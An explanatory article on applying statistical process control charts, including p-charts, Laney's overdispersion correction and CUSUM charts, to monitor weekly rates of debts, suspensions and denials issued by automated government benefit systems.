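# Statistical process control for monitoring automated administrative decisions

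## Control charts and streams of automated decisions

Statistical process control is a set of methods for judging whether a repeated process has changed. Engineers in the American telephone industry developed it in the 1920s to tell whether a bad month of faulty parts reflected a real problem or chance. The central tool is the control chart, which plots a measure over time with limits showing the range expected from ordinary variation. Hospitals later used the same charts to monitor infections and deaths.

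Government agencies also run processes that repeat thousands of times a week. An automated administrative decision is a decision about a person's benefit, debt, tax or penalty that software makes or triggers without individual human judgement. Many of these are adverse actions, meaning a debt, sanction, suspension or denial. An agency could plot its weekly count of adverse actions on a control chart, which might show fairly quickly that something had changed. The chart would not show whether the decisions were right, and this limitation accounts for much of the difficulty of the subject.

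### How a record becomes a debt

A rule engine is software that runs every case through a list of conditions and consequences, such as "if recorded earnings exceed the limit, stop the payment". A data match joins two files, such as a benefit roll and an employers' payroll file, on an identifier such as a tax number, and compares a figure that appears in both. If the figures differ by more than a set amount, the software flags the case and sends a letter asking the person to explain the difference by a certain date. If the file shows no reply by then, another rule treats the difference as an overpayment and enters a debt, or suspends the payment. A further rule may start deducting instalments from the next month's benefit. All this can happen without an official opening the file.

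A wrong rule makes the same mistake in every case that fits its conditions, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered more or less at random. In an invented example, an agency matches 20,000 records a week and normally sends 1,000 letters. A new rule adds up earnings wrongly whenever a person has two employers, as 800 of the 20,000 do. All 800 get a letter, and this happens each week until somebody changes the rule. About 40 of them would have had a letter anyway, so the weekly total rises to about 1,760. Chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 90 either way, so a control chart would signal in the first week.

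Now suppose that only 40 people a week have two employers. The rule is still wrong about all of them, but it adds only 38 letters to a count that normally varies by more than that. Cumulative sum charts, which add up small departures over many weeks, are designed to detect faults of this size. A chart of totals can only show the size of the disturbance, which is a poor guide to how badly the rule treats the people it affects.

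When an automated system applies a faulty rule, each appeal corrects only one decision. The legal scholar Citron (2008) argued on related grounds that automation makes parts of adversarial justice ineffective, and that structured, inquisitorial quality control of the rules inside the software could partly replace them.

### Ordinary variation and variation with a cause

Control charts are based on an idea from Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asked readers to write the letter a repeatedly, trying to make every copy the same. Nobody can do this, because the paper is rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are other influences that no one could list. Yet one person's a's stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from another person's. Shewhart concluded that even a controlled quality always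 varies, but within limits. He therefore defined a phenomenon as controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. Predicting within limits means that we can give the approximate probability that the phenomenon will fall inside them.

Shewhart used "chance cause" for any unknown cause, but noted that systems of chance causes differ. Most people would bet on the proportion of heads in a hundred coin tosses thirty years from now, but few would bet on the price of a stock then. The tosses come from a constant system of causes, as do death rates in a large and uniform population. In most factories he found additional causes, which engineers called assignable causes, and he postulated that people could find and remove them. Later writers mostly call the causes of ordinary variation "common causes". In a benefits office, ordinary variation would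 come from how many claimants changed jobs that month, while a software release or a garbled payroll file would be an assignable cause.

Shewhart acknowledged that mathematics could not prove any of this useful. A criterion for when to look for trouble had to be justified by its results, and he offered some evidence that his was. Bell tracked about thirty kinds of telephone part, made in lots running into the millions a year. In 1923–24 these items showed 68% control, by his measure, and 1.4% of the parts were defective. Engineers looked for the causes of the points outside the limits, and by 1926 control had risen to 84% and defects had fallen to 0.8%. In another trial, researchers took 204 resistance readings on a cheaper insulating material and plotted them in averages of four. Several averages fell outside the limits. The researchers found and removed some of the causes, and the next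 series stayed within the limits. Considerable further work found no other causes.

A company reported these results about its own factories, with no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 1.4% to 0.8% the charts caused. The insulation trial is better evidence for the narrower claim that the limits separate variation worth investigating from the rest.

### The parts of a chart

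One of Shewhart's examples contains nearly everything a chart needs. For twelve months, inspectors counted defective pieces among two types of telephone apparatus. The upper limits below are recalculated from his averages and set three standard errors above the mean. A standard error is the typical size of a chance departure from the mean for a given sample size.

| Apparatus | Average inspected per month | Average defective | Two worst months | Upper limit | Months outside |
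|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 483 | 1.09% | 3.01% and 2.80% | 2.5% | 2 |
| Type B | 149 | 0.95% | 3.03% and 2.80% | 3.3% | 0 |

Types A and B both had about 3 percent defective pieces in their worst months. Type B's 3 defective pieces out of 99 could easily be due to chance, but type A's 15 out of 498 is unlikely to be. Engineers using Shewhart's limits therefore looked for trouble in type A but had no reason to in type B. An official comparing a small local office with a large one by eye would probably miss this difference.

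The average is the chart's expected value. It comes from a baseline, which is the past period, forecast or standard that also supplies the variation for the limits. The chart signals when a value falls outside the control limits, whose formulas are given in the next section. A signal is only a reason to investigate. According to the 2023 guide *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, about 3 in 1,000 points will fall more than three standard errors from the average even when the process is stable and its points are uncorrelated and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If nothing is assumed about the distribution, the share could be as high as about 11%.

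Practitioners divide the work into two phases. In Phase I they examine past data, find unusual points and trace their causes, exclude those whose cause is known and removable, and then set the expected value and limits. In Phase II they plot new data against those limits as it arrives. The guide adds a phase before these, for choosing the measure and checking the data, and one after, for maintaining the chart. It also quotes Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's, who described quality control as "90% engineering and 10% statistics." For an agency, the engineering would mean knowing, for example, that a software release caused a jump in March. It would also mean keeping an awkward month in the data when it has no such explanation, since removing valid data biases the limits.

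Administrative decisions are in some ways closer to hospital data than to factory data. In *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Woodall (2006) noted that health charts use yes-or-no outcomes far more than industrial charts do, often cover every case instead of a sample, and have to allow for patients who differ in risk from the start. These differences also apply to decisions about benefit claimants. Woodall also complained that health-care users often blur the two phases of control charting, which are establishing a baseline and monitoring against it. An agency that starts charting on the day its system goes live would make the same mistake.

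### In control and wrong

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a week and has wrongly suspended 30% of them since its first day. Chance will move the weekly number of wrong suspensions between about 257 and 343. Nearly every week falls inside those limits, so the chart will rarely signal, even though some 15,600 people a year lose payments they should have had. By Shewhart's definition this system is in statistical control, because next week's number of wrong suspensions can be predicted within limits. If a programmer then repaired the rule and wrong suspensions fell to 20 a week, the chart would signal at once, and its first signal of a real change would mark an improvement.

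The example also makes monitoring look easier than it is, because it assumes that somebody knows which suspensions were wrong. The software records only how many suspensions it made. To learn how many were mistaken, people have to review the cases or a random sample of them. The two-employer rule shows the same weakness. If it had been in the software at launch, 1,760 letters a week would have gone into the baseline as the normal figure.

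W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to spread Shewhart's methods, saw control charts as a way to help sort out who should act on a problem. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) wrote that simple charts show production workers when action on their part will do some good, and also indicate the level of responsibility for acting. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) is concerned with measuring the trouble that comes from causes "that only management can act on." When a process is stable and still produces bad work, workers can't fix it by trying harder, because the faults come from the design. In an automated system the design is the rule, and responsibility lies with whoever approved it.

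Alongside its control chart, an agency needs a standard that does not depend on the past error rate, such as a maximum acceptable share of wrong decisions. A system that gets 30% of its decisions wrong would fail any reasonable standard in its first week, provided that somebody checks the cases.

### Quality control on paperwork

The methods reached government paperwork early, largely through Deming. According to Mann (2016), in *W. Edwards Deming (1900—1993)*, Deming arranged for Shewhart to lecture at the Department of Agriculture's graduate school in 1938, and the Census Bureau hired Deming the next year as its head mathematician and adviser on sampling. Some of the Bureau's long-serving staff hated sampling, since a census had always been complete. In *On sample inspection in the processing of census returns* (1941), Deming and Geoffrey applied sampling to the Bureau's own clerical work,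 checking part of the output instead of all of it. Deming later looked at the income statistics of the US tax authority, the IRS, which numbered, sampled, edited, coded and tabulated more than 61 million returns a year. He called the scale gigantic and treated the paperwork as a form of mass production to which quality control could apply.

Much of this clerical work used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample from a batch and either passes the batch or sends it back. This tests correctness, because somebody redoes the work, but unlike charting it reveals little about whether the process is drifting. In *Statistical Quality Control at Statistics Canada*, Booth and Mudryk describe the agency moving beyond acceptance sampling towards a fuller system of control. For automated decisions, the obvious way to combine the two methods is to have people recheck a random sample each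 week and chart the share they find wrong.

After the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before losing their payments, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings would not be enough. He also wanted agencies to run a quality assurance system (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). His supporting report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described caseload management as "the management side" of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He developed the theme in a 1974 law review article.

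The Conference's recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), said that agencies should set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to improve. They should start at once on statistical reporting that separated types of case and stages of the process, and that identified the management unit or even the individual adjudicator behind the decisions. The reporting should also distinguish between the decision itself, the gathering of evidence and the regularity of the procedure. The recommendation reported no error rates. For software, the equivalent of the individual adjudicator would be the version of the rule that made the decision, and an agency can break down its results this way only if it stores the version number with each decision.

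In Britain, John Seddon's consultancy, Vanguard, introduced the charts to housing benefit offices as "capability charts". The main interest there was in delay and repeated work. In *Taking on the system*, Seddon (2008) attacked the Audit Commission, which then audited English councils, for pushing them into factory-style front and back offices for benefits. LocalGov (2013) describes a manager, Radford, who studied his own service and found that one person might need up to ten transactions to get what they came for. Following central guidance had created "failure demand", contacts caused by the office failing to do something or to do it right. Audit Wales' *Lean & Systems Thinking in the Public Sector in Wales* (2010) reported case studies in which managing by targets had led to longer end-to-end waits.

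None of this measures how often decisions are wrong, and case studies by people already committed to a method are weak evidence that it works. Failure demand could still be useful to an agency that sends automated letters, because if a new rule produces bad letters, people may call about them weeks before any appeal arrives.

### What agencies are known to do

Quality assurance in American agencies consists largely of people reviewing other people's decisions. *Veterans' Benefits*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, covered a statistical quality control system at the veterans' department. After GAO found problems, the department required its regional offices to review randomly selected cases and developed measures of processing quality. It was still only planning to study whether it could measure the extent of erroneous payments.

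Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) revisited the 1973 recommendation in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*. They relied heavily on the Social Security Administration because few agencies had comparable experience, and reported that many others had only recently committed to quality assurance programmes. Timeliness had fairly simple measures, but measures of accuracy were "comparatively underdeveloped," and agencies defined accuracy differently. Social Security wanted decisions that were factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy, while the Board of Veterans' Appeals counted a decision as accurate if it was free of deficiencies. The Conference's later recommendation, also titled *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, defines quality assurance as a way to find and remedy systemic problems as well as errors in single cases.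 That aim is at least appropriate for a faulty rule, which causes systemic problems.

It is unclear whether any agency keeps a control chart of the debts or suspensions its software issues. None of the programmes described here is an example, but this is only weak evidence of absence, since an agency could run such charts internally for years without publishing anything about them. The direct evidence from government concerns clerical processing, human adjudication and waiting times. The evidence on how charts behave week after week, with real false alarms and delays, comes mainly from factories and hospitals, where someone checks a machine or a ward when a point falls outside the limits. In a benefits agency, that person would need the authority to examine the rule behind the decisions.

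## Charting weekly rates of debts, sanctions and denials

An agency has to decide which number to plot before it can draw a control chart. The obvious choice is a raw count, such as suspensions per week. It could also divide that count by the number of cases its software processed or the number of people on its rolls, or add up the money at stake. The choice matters because a fault that clearly changes one of these measures can leave another unchanged.

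### What to divide by

A hypothetical agency uses software that reviews 20,000 cases a week and suspends payment in 800 (4%) of them. The agency has about a million people on its rolls, so the software reviews each person's case roughly once a year.

Suppose the government orders a crackdown, and weekly reviews and suspensions both rise tenfold, to 200,000 and 8,000. A chart of suspensions per review would show no change, because the rate is still 4%. But weekly suspensions per 1,000 people on the rolls would rise from 0.8 to 8. If a quarter of suspensions were wrong both before and after the crackdown, wrongful suspensions would rise from 200 a week to 2,000, and an official who watches only the rate per review would miss the increase.

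Extra cases can also hide a fault by lowering the overall rate. Suppose the agency adds 20,000 low-risk cases a week, of which 1% end in suspension, and in the same week a bad rule wrongly suspends another 400 people among the original cases. The agency now makes 1,400 suspensions in 40,000 reviews, so the rate drops from 4% to 3.5%.

Another easy mistake is to pick a denominator that the fault inflates. In the earlier example of the two-employer rule, weekly letters rose from 1,000 to about 1,760. If 60% of letters go unanswered and become debts, debts rise from 600 to about 1,056, but debts per letter stay at 60%. The denominator should be counted before the suspect rule is applied, which here means using the 20,000 records that went into the match.

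Some faults change the size of debts but not their number. If the software starts adding a penalty twice, the agency issues the same number of debts but each is too large, and only a chart of debt amounts will show the fault. One very large debt can dominate a week's total, so the median debt is worth plotting beside the average. *I Prime Chart for Measurement Data With Variable Subgroup Sizes (and more)* describes a chart for measured amounts that allows the number of cases to vary from point to point.

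Reversals on appeal come closer to measuring error than these rates do, but they arrive late and cover only people who appeal. For the weekly chart, the agency should probably plot the rate per review and the rate per person on the rolls side by side. It already has both figures, and if one moves without the other, the number of reviews per person has changed.

### Limits for proportions and for events

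The software either suspends a case or doesn't, so suspensions per review are a proportion, and the standard chart for proportions is the p-chart. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives its limits as

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p̄ is the average proportion in the baseline and n is the number of cases in the week. For the example agency the square root is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 20,000), or about 0.139 percentage points. The limits are therefore 3.58% and 4.42%, which is 717 and 883 suspensions.

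Debts are different, because one person can receive several in a month. The u-chart is for events per unit, and its limits are

ū ± 3√(ū/n)

where ū is the average rate and n is the number of units, such as thousands of people on the rolls. Schuh and Canham-Chervak (2014), in *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring*, chose it for injuries in the US Army, since a soldier can be hurt more than once. Applied to the example agency's 0.8 suspensions per 1,000 people, it gives limits of 0.715 and 0.885, or 715 and 885 suspensions. That is almost the same answer as the p-chart's, because the formulas nearly agree when events are rare.

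Choosing the wrong chart of the two would do little harm here. The u-chart's formula assumes that events are independent, which is a bigger problem. If one error produces five debts for each person it affects, the agency should count people rather than debts.

Schuh and Canham-Chervak put the usual minimum baseline at 20 to 25 points. They also favour shorter periods, because a monthly chart signals sooner than a quarterly one and two years of monthly data already provide 24 points. By the same reasoning, an agency could start a weekly chart after about six months, although that baseline would not cover a full year of seasonal variation.

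### Splitting the total

Suppose ten rules share the agency's reviews equally, and suspensions under one rule double from 80 a week to 160. The agency's total rises from 800 to 880, or 4.4% of reviews, which is just inside the upper limit. On the rule's own chart, with 2,000 reviews a week, the new rate is 8%, well above the upper limit of about 5.3%. Splitting by region can similarly expose a garbled file from one area's employers, and splitting by channel can expose a web form that loses people's attachments.

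Splitting also helps when the mix of cases changes. Suppose one claimant in seven is self-employed, and the software suspends 10% of the self-employed and 3% of everyone else. The overall rate is 4%. If the self-employed share doubles to two in seven, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though neither group's rate has changed. Hospital statisticians use risk adjustment to deal with the differences between patients that Woodall noted. They work out each patient's expected risk before drawing the chart.

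An agency could work out expected suspensions in the same way, but it has to be careful about what it adjusts for. If the software has always suspended disabled claimants at twice the rate of other people, and the agency builds that into the expected value, the chart won't flag the disparity. The agency therefore needs to compare groups with one another as well as with their own past. *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door* does this for Americans' access to online health services. It plots each population group against the national figure, with wider limits for groups whose data are less precise, and treats a group outside the limits only as something to look into.

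Splitting the data stops helping when the groups become too small. A group with 100 reviews a week averages four suspensions and has an upper limit of nearly 10%, so a doubling to eight would not trigger a signal. Combining several weeks tightens the limits but delays the signal. More charts also produce more false alarms.

### Counts that should be zero

Some events should never happen. These might include a suspension under a withdrawn rule, a debt larger than everything the person was ever paid, or a sanction on someone with a recorded medical exemption. Their expected value and variation are both zero, so a single event is a signal, and somebody should open that file the same day. The agency needs to list these events before launch and run a query that looks for them. This check needs no baseline, so it works from the first day, when every other chart is still collecting data.

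Rare events are harder to chart than forbidden ones. Suppose the agency accepts that its software will suspend a terminally ill person by mistake about once in 100,000 reviews, or every five weeks. A weekly chart would show mostly zeros. For such data, especially when the rate is below 1 in 100, Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, suggests the g-chart, which plots the number of cases between one event and the next. If a second mistake follows the first within 1,000 reviews, the agency can see this without waiting for the week to end. Chance alone would produce a gap that short only about 1% of the time. Woodall describes a related method, designed for monitoring birth defects, that signals when several gaps in a row are all shorter than a set number.

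### Runs and trends

A rate can sit above its average for months without crossing a limit. Schuh and Canham-Chervak list the rules that the manufacturer Western Electric added in the 1950s to detect such patterns. Under these rules, a chart also signals if two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, if four out of five lie at least one standard deviation away, or if eight in a row fall on the same side of it. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, official guidance for hospitals in New South Wales, lists three signals: one point outside the limits, seven in a row on one side of the mean, or five in a row rising or falling.

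Each extra rule adds false alarms. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates that three-sigma limits alone, with a 3-in-1,000 chance of a stray point, give one false alarm in about 370 points, or seven years of weekly data. Statisticians call this figure the average run length. If successive weeks are independent, seven in a row on one side will occur by chance about once in 127 weeks, and eight in a row about once in 255. Five in a row rising or falling produces the most false alarms of these rules, roughly one every 70 weeks. An agency that adopted the whole New South Wales list would get a false alarm a little more than once a year on each chart.

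The same source reports a simulation of 2,000 charts with 24 points each. In half of them, the last 12 points were shifted by two standard deviations. A pair of run rules, used without control limits, signalled in 885 of the 1,000 charts with a shift and in 73 of the 1,000 without one. That is quite good, though real faults don't always appear as a single, clear step.

The trend rule looks like the weakest of them. Minitab's *Assistant Attribute Control Charts*, a technical paper on the company's own statistical software, reports that a rule for runs on one side of the average made p-charts and u-charts much better at detecting small shifts, while slightly increasing false alarms. Minitab left the trend rule out of that tool.

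### More variation than chance allows

Automated decisions in one weekly run share a set of rules and an employers' file, so their outcomes tend to rise or fall together. The p-chart formula doesn't account for this because it treats decisions as independent, with the same probability of each outcome. JMP's *Control Charts to Monitor More Than One Source of Variation*, a tutorial from another software company, explains more generally that work done in batches can have several sources of ordinary variation.

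Even a very small correlation between decisions makes the formula understate the variation. If any two decisions in the same week have a correlation of about 0.0002, the example agency's weekly rate will have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, more than twice the 0.139 that the formula gives. Limits at 3.58% and 4.42% would then be only about 1.4 standard deviations from the average, and the agency would get a false alarm roughly one week in six, or eight or nine times a year.

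This is overdispersion, and it gets worse as weekly volume grows. At 200,000 reviews a week the limits narrow to 3.87% and 4.13%, but the week-to-week differences that come from shared files and rules do not shrink, so the chart would signal in about five weeks out of eight.

Mohammed, Panesar, Laney and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes*, warn that on large health datasets most points may fall outside the control limits and mislead people into the wrong action. One of their datasets covers twenty weeks in England's major emergency departments, with about 280,000 attendances a week. On average, staff saw 95.3% of patients within four hours, and the p-chart limits lie only about 0.12 percentage points either side of that average. On the published figures, sixteen of the twenty weeks fall outside the limits.

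*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* plots the same weeks on an I chart, which takes its limits from the differences between successive points, and finds nothing unusual. It recommends drawing both charts. If the I chart's limits are much wider than the other chart's, the binomial (coin-tossing) assumption does not hold.

### Laney's correction and its price

Laney, a quality engineer and statistics professor, published a correction in 2002 that keeps the p-chart's allowance for weeks of different sizes. It first converts each week's rate into a z-score, the distance from the average divided by that week's standard error. It then takes the average difference between successive z-scores, ignoring sign, and divides by 1.128, which is the average difference to expect between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The result, σz, multiplies the width of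 the limits:

p̄ ± 3σz√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

If the data behave like coin tosses, σz is close to 1 and the limits barely change. For the example agency, σz is 0.3 divided by 0.139, or about 2.2, and the limits widen to 3.1% and 4.9%. For the emergency department figures, σz is about 10.6 and the limits are roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, which contain all twenty weeks.

Schuh and Canham-Chervak used the same correction on the Army's u-charts. Even with the wider limits, one quarter at the start of 2012 stood out at Fort Bragg. The rise occurred across the whole Army, but they couldn't identify the cause, so they left the point in the baseline.

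Correcting the example agency's chart brings false alarms back down to about one in seven years but slows detection. The table compares its detection speed with that of an agency whose rates vary only by chance, which could safely use the narrow limits.

| Wrongful suspensions added each week | Average weeks to a signal: limits 3.58% and 4.42%, chance variation only | Average weeks to a signal: limits 3.1% and 4.9%, standard deviation 0.3 points |
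|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 102 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.6 |

A fault that wrongly suspends 100 people a week would run for about eleven weeks and affect about 1,100 people before the corrected chart signalled. A fault that suspends 40 a week would probably run for nearly two years before the chart signalled.

The run rules shorten some of these delays. A rule that signals after seven points in a row above the average would detect the fault of 40 after about 26 weeks, instead of 102. Western Electric's two-out-of-three rule detects the fault of 100 in about seven weeks, and on the upper side it gives a false alarm only about once in 1,000 weeks. It seems to offer a better trade-off between speed and false alarms than most of the other rules.

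All this assumes that the agency knows how much its weekly rates normally vary, but it has to estimate this. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data and their application* (2024) criticises the common formulas, including a corrected u-chart, because they ignore the uncertainty in that estimate and so give limits that are too narrow, especially with a short history. With 25 weeks of baseline data, an estimate of σz will typically be off by nearly a fifth. If it is a fifth too small, false alarms occur about once every 61 weeks instead of once every 370.

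### Quiet weeks and backlogs

Laney's factor multiplies the standard error, so it assumes that the excess variation shrinks in bigger weeks just as chance variation does. For shared rules and files this is probably wrong. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, faced the same question when comparing English hospital trusts for the national regulator. They tried a multiplier similar in form to Laney's and also an additive model, in which every trust has its own true level and those levels vary with a variance of τ². The limits are then

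average ± 3√(s² + τ²)

where s is the ordinary standard error. More cases make s smaller but leave τ alone. An article in Significance, a statistics magazine, explains why limits of this kind stay wide for large hospitals: all the patients in a trust share its effect, so adding patients does not average it out.

The same model applies to weekly data. For the example agency, the two methods give identical limits in a normal week but very different limits when the volume changes.

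| Reviews in the week | Plain p-chart | Laney's multiplier | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.17% to 4.83% | 2.20% to 5.80% | 2.85% to 5.15% |
| 20,000 | 3.58% to 4.42% | 3.10% to 4.90% | 3.10% to 4.90% |
| 80,000 | 3.79% to 4.21% | 3.55% to 4.45% | 3.18% to 4.82% |

If the additive model is correct, Laney's limits are too loose in a quiet holiday week and too tight in a week when the agency clears a backlog. About one in ten of those backlog weeks would give a false alarm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the additive model usually fitted hospital data better. In figures for one quarter of 2006, the death rate at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose poor care later led to a public inquiry, was above the upper limit under the additive correction but within it under the multiplier.

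Woodall wrote in 2006 that many questions about adjusting for overdispersion were unresolved, and statisticians have continued to work on them. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (2021) offers a method for cases where the normal rate and the number of cases both vary, and reports that it avoids some performance problems of commonly used methods. An agency with steady weekly volumes can ignore most of this work.

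### When one week resembles the last

Laney's correction also assumes that successive weeks are independent. In benefit data they often aren't, because a slow rise in casual work or a lingering backlog can keep the rate high for weeks. Neighbouring weeks then differ less than distant ones, so a method that measures variation from one week to the next will underestimate the overall variation. If each week has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the example agency's corrected limits are about 3.4% and 4.6%, and false alarms occur about once in 29 weeks. Run rules are affected more, because each week has a two in three chance of falling on the same side of the average as the week before, compared with one in two if weeks were independent. Long runs therefore become common even when nothing is wrong.

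Paydays can have the opposite effect. If many claimants receive fortnightly wages, the suspension rate might alternate between 3.7% and 4.3%. The rate would then change by about 0.6 points every week, and the correction would set limits at roughly 2.4% and 5.6%, even though the pattern is completely regular. A fault that added 200 wrongful suspensions a week would not push the rate outside those limits. A late payroll file has a similar effect because it makes the rate too low one week and too high the next.

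The simplest remedy for the fortnightly pattern is to plot periods that contain a whole cycle, or to give payday weeks their own expected value. The late file matters less if the agency dates each suspension by the pay period that led to it. People paid every four weeks get thirteen payments a year, so they appear to earn double in one calendar month. An agency can mark those months in advance.

When the pattern has no such simple cause, statisticians can forecast each week from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors. Woodall notes that surveillance of infectious diseases often uses time series models to allow for the seasons. But when a forecast relies heavily on the previous week, a lasting fault soon becomes part of the forecast. Schuh and Canham-Chervak list autocorrelation, this resemblance between successive points, among the practical difficulties of charting health data.

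### What wide limits can hide

The main objection to widening the limits is that a fault may be causing the extra variation. Suppose that in five scattered weeks of a 25-week baseline, a corrupt payroll file caused 300 wrongful suspensions, and nobody noticed. The rate in those weeks was about 5.5%. Laney's method treats the jumps as ordinary variation and puts the limits at about 2.1% and 6.5%. All five bad weeks fall inside these limits, so the chart would not flag them or another week like them.

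Spiegelhalter and colleagues try to prevent this by Winsorizing the z-scores. They rank the scores and replace the most extreme ones, perhaps a tenth at each end, with the next most extreme value, so that outliers have less influence on the limits meant to detect them. This works when there are few bad points, but with five bad weeks in 25, the value that replaces the worst ones would itself come from a bad week.

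The effect on hospital charts can be large. In a comparison of 41 hospitals treating heart patients, reported in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, several were outliers before the correction, but afterwards only one was worse than expected and one better. It is hard to tell from this whether the correction removed false alarms or real problems. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* suggests that it can do some of both. The study found signs of systematic differences in mortality among Dutch intensive care units inside the widened limits, where differences are usually attributed to chance alone.

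*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that overdispersion is useful evidence that people don't yet understand the process, so they should look for the missing explanation first and use statistical correction only as a last resort. On this view, the example agency should start with the uncorrected p-chart of its baseline and try to explain the weeks outside the limits by file, rule version and payday. It should fix the causes that are faults and build the others into the expected value, then widen the limits only for the variation it can't explain. This takes much more work than multiplying by 2.2, and the agency will probably never explain some of the weeks.

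Spiegelhalter and colleagues say that one cause of overdispersion is the use of measures that mostly reflect policy choices rather than chance. This is a particular problem for automated decisions, because an agency's suspension rate largely reflects the rule that officials choose. In extreme cases, the researchers suggest, it may be better to set the statistics aside and sort results by thresholds based on outside judgement.

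## Cumulative sum charts for small, lasting rises in error

The example agency's widened chart needed an average of 102 weeks to detect a fault that wrongly suspended 40 extra people a week, because the resulting rate of 4.2% has only about a 1% chance of crossing the upper limit in any one week. Fifty weeks averaging 4.2% would together be strong evidence of a change, but the three-sigma rule compares each week with the limits separately and does not combine evidence across weeks.

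Charts of the gaps between rare events can have the same weakness. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) replaces a chart that uses only the latest gap with one that accumulates evidence. The new chart did better in nearly all the simulated scenarios. It is a variant of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

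### The running total

In a university lecture in *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) builds the CUSUM from a running total. Each week, the analyst adds the number of errors found minus the number expected. If people normally find 5 errors a week and a fault doubles this to 10, the total climbs by about 5 a week. The total also moves away from zero by chance when nothing is wrong. If the weekly count has a standard deviation of 2.2, the total has a standard deviation of about 16 after a year, so a total of 15 would be little evidence of a fault.

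Page's chart makes two changes. It subtracts a reference value, k, which is larger than the normal count, so the total tends to fall in ordinary weeks. And whenever the total would drop below zero, it goes back to zero:

C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − k)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the number of errors in week t, and C<sub>t</sub> is the total after that week. The chart signals when C<sub>t</sub> exceeds a set level, h. A higher h reduces false alarms but slows detection.

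*Debate*, an article on how best to monitor surgeons, explains that the reset lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a run of good results. Without the reset, a normal count of 5 errors a week and a reference value of 7.24 would take the total to about −116 after a year. If a fault then doubled the errors, the total would take about 42 weeks to return to zero.

### Weights for right and wrong decisions

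To choose k, the agency has to specify the normal error rate and the error rate it wants to detect. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* defines the second as the smallest unacceptable failure probability. The first is usually an average of past results, but the guide to the hospital-monitoring R package cusum notes that it could also be defined politically. Doing so builds an absolute standard into the chart. A chart designed around a normal rate of 5% and a rate to detect of 10% would signal within the first week for the system that had wrongly suspended 30% of its cases since launch.

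Suppose the example agency has people re-examine a random 100 of its 800 weekly suspensions. They normally find 5% wrong, and the agency wants to know if this rises to 10%. For each file, it can calculate how many times as probable the result would be at the higher rate as at the lower one. A wrong suspension is 0.10/0.05 = 2 times as probable. A correct one is 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 times as probable, so it is weak evidence that the error rate has not risen.

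If the files are independent, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each wrong suspension adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the total and each correct one subtracts 0.054. About thirteen correct suspensions cancel one wrong one. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) used log-likelihood weights like these for deaths and survivals in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, and updated the total after every patient.

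For a week with x errors among 100 files, the weights add up to

0.693x − 0.054(100 − x) = 0.747(x − 7.24)

This is Page's formula with a reference value of 7.24 errors, multiplied by 0.747, which only changes the units. In general, for n files and error rates p₀ and p₁,

k = n ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))]

In a normal week the total tends to fall by 2.24, and at a 10% error rate it tends to rise by 2.76.

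According to Steiner and colleagues, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects the chosen change faster on average. The proof covers only the change the agency designed the chart to detect, here a rise from 5% to exactly 10%. A smaller or larger rise might require a different k.

The weights also determine what crossing h means. If h is 5 errors, the total crosses it when the results since the total was last zero are at least 42 times as probable at a 10% error rate as at 5%. The chart always uses the most suspicious recent stretch of weeks, and over several years chance alone will produce a stretch that crosses h, so a crossing does not mean the odds are 42 to 1 that something is wrong.

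### Nine weeks of reviews

In this invented run of data, the fault begins in week 7. The chart uses k = 7.24 and h = 5.

| Week | Errors in 100 files | Errors minus 7.24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | +1.76 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 5 | −2.24 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −4.24 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | −1.24 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | +0.76 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 10 | +2.76 | 3.52 |
| 9 | 9 | +1.76 | 5.28 |

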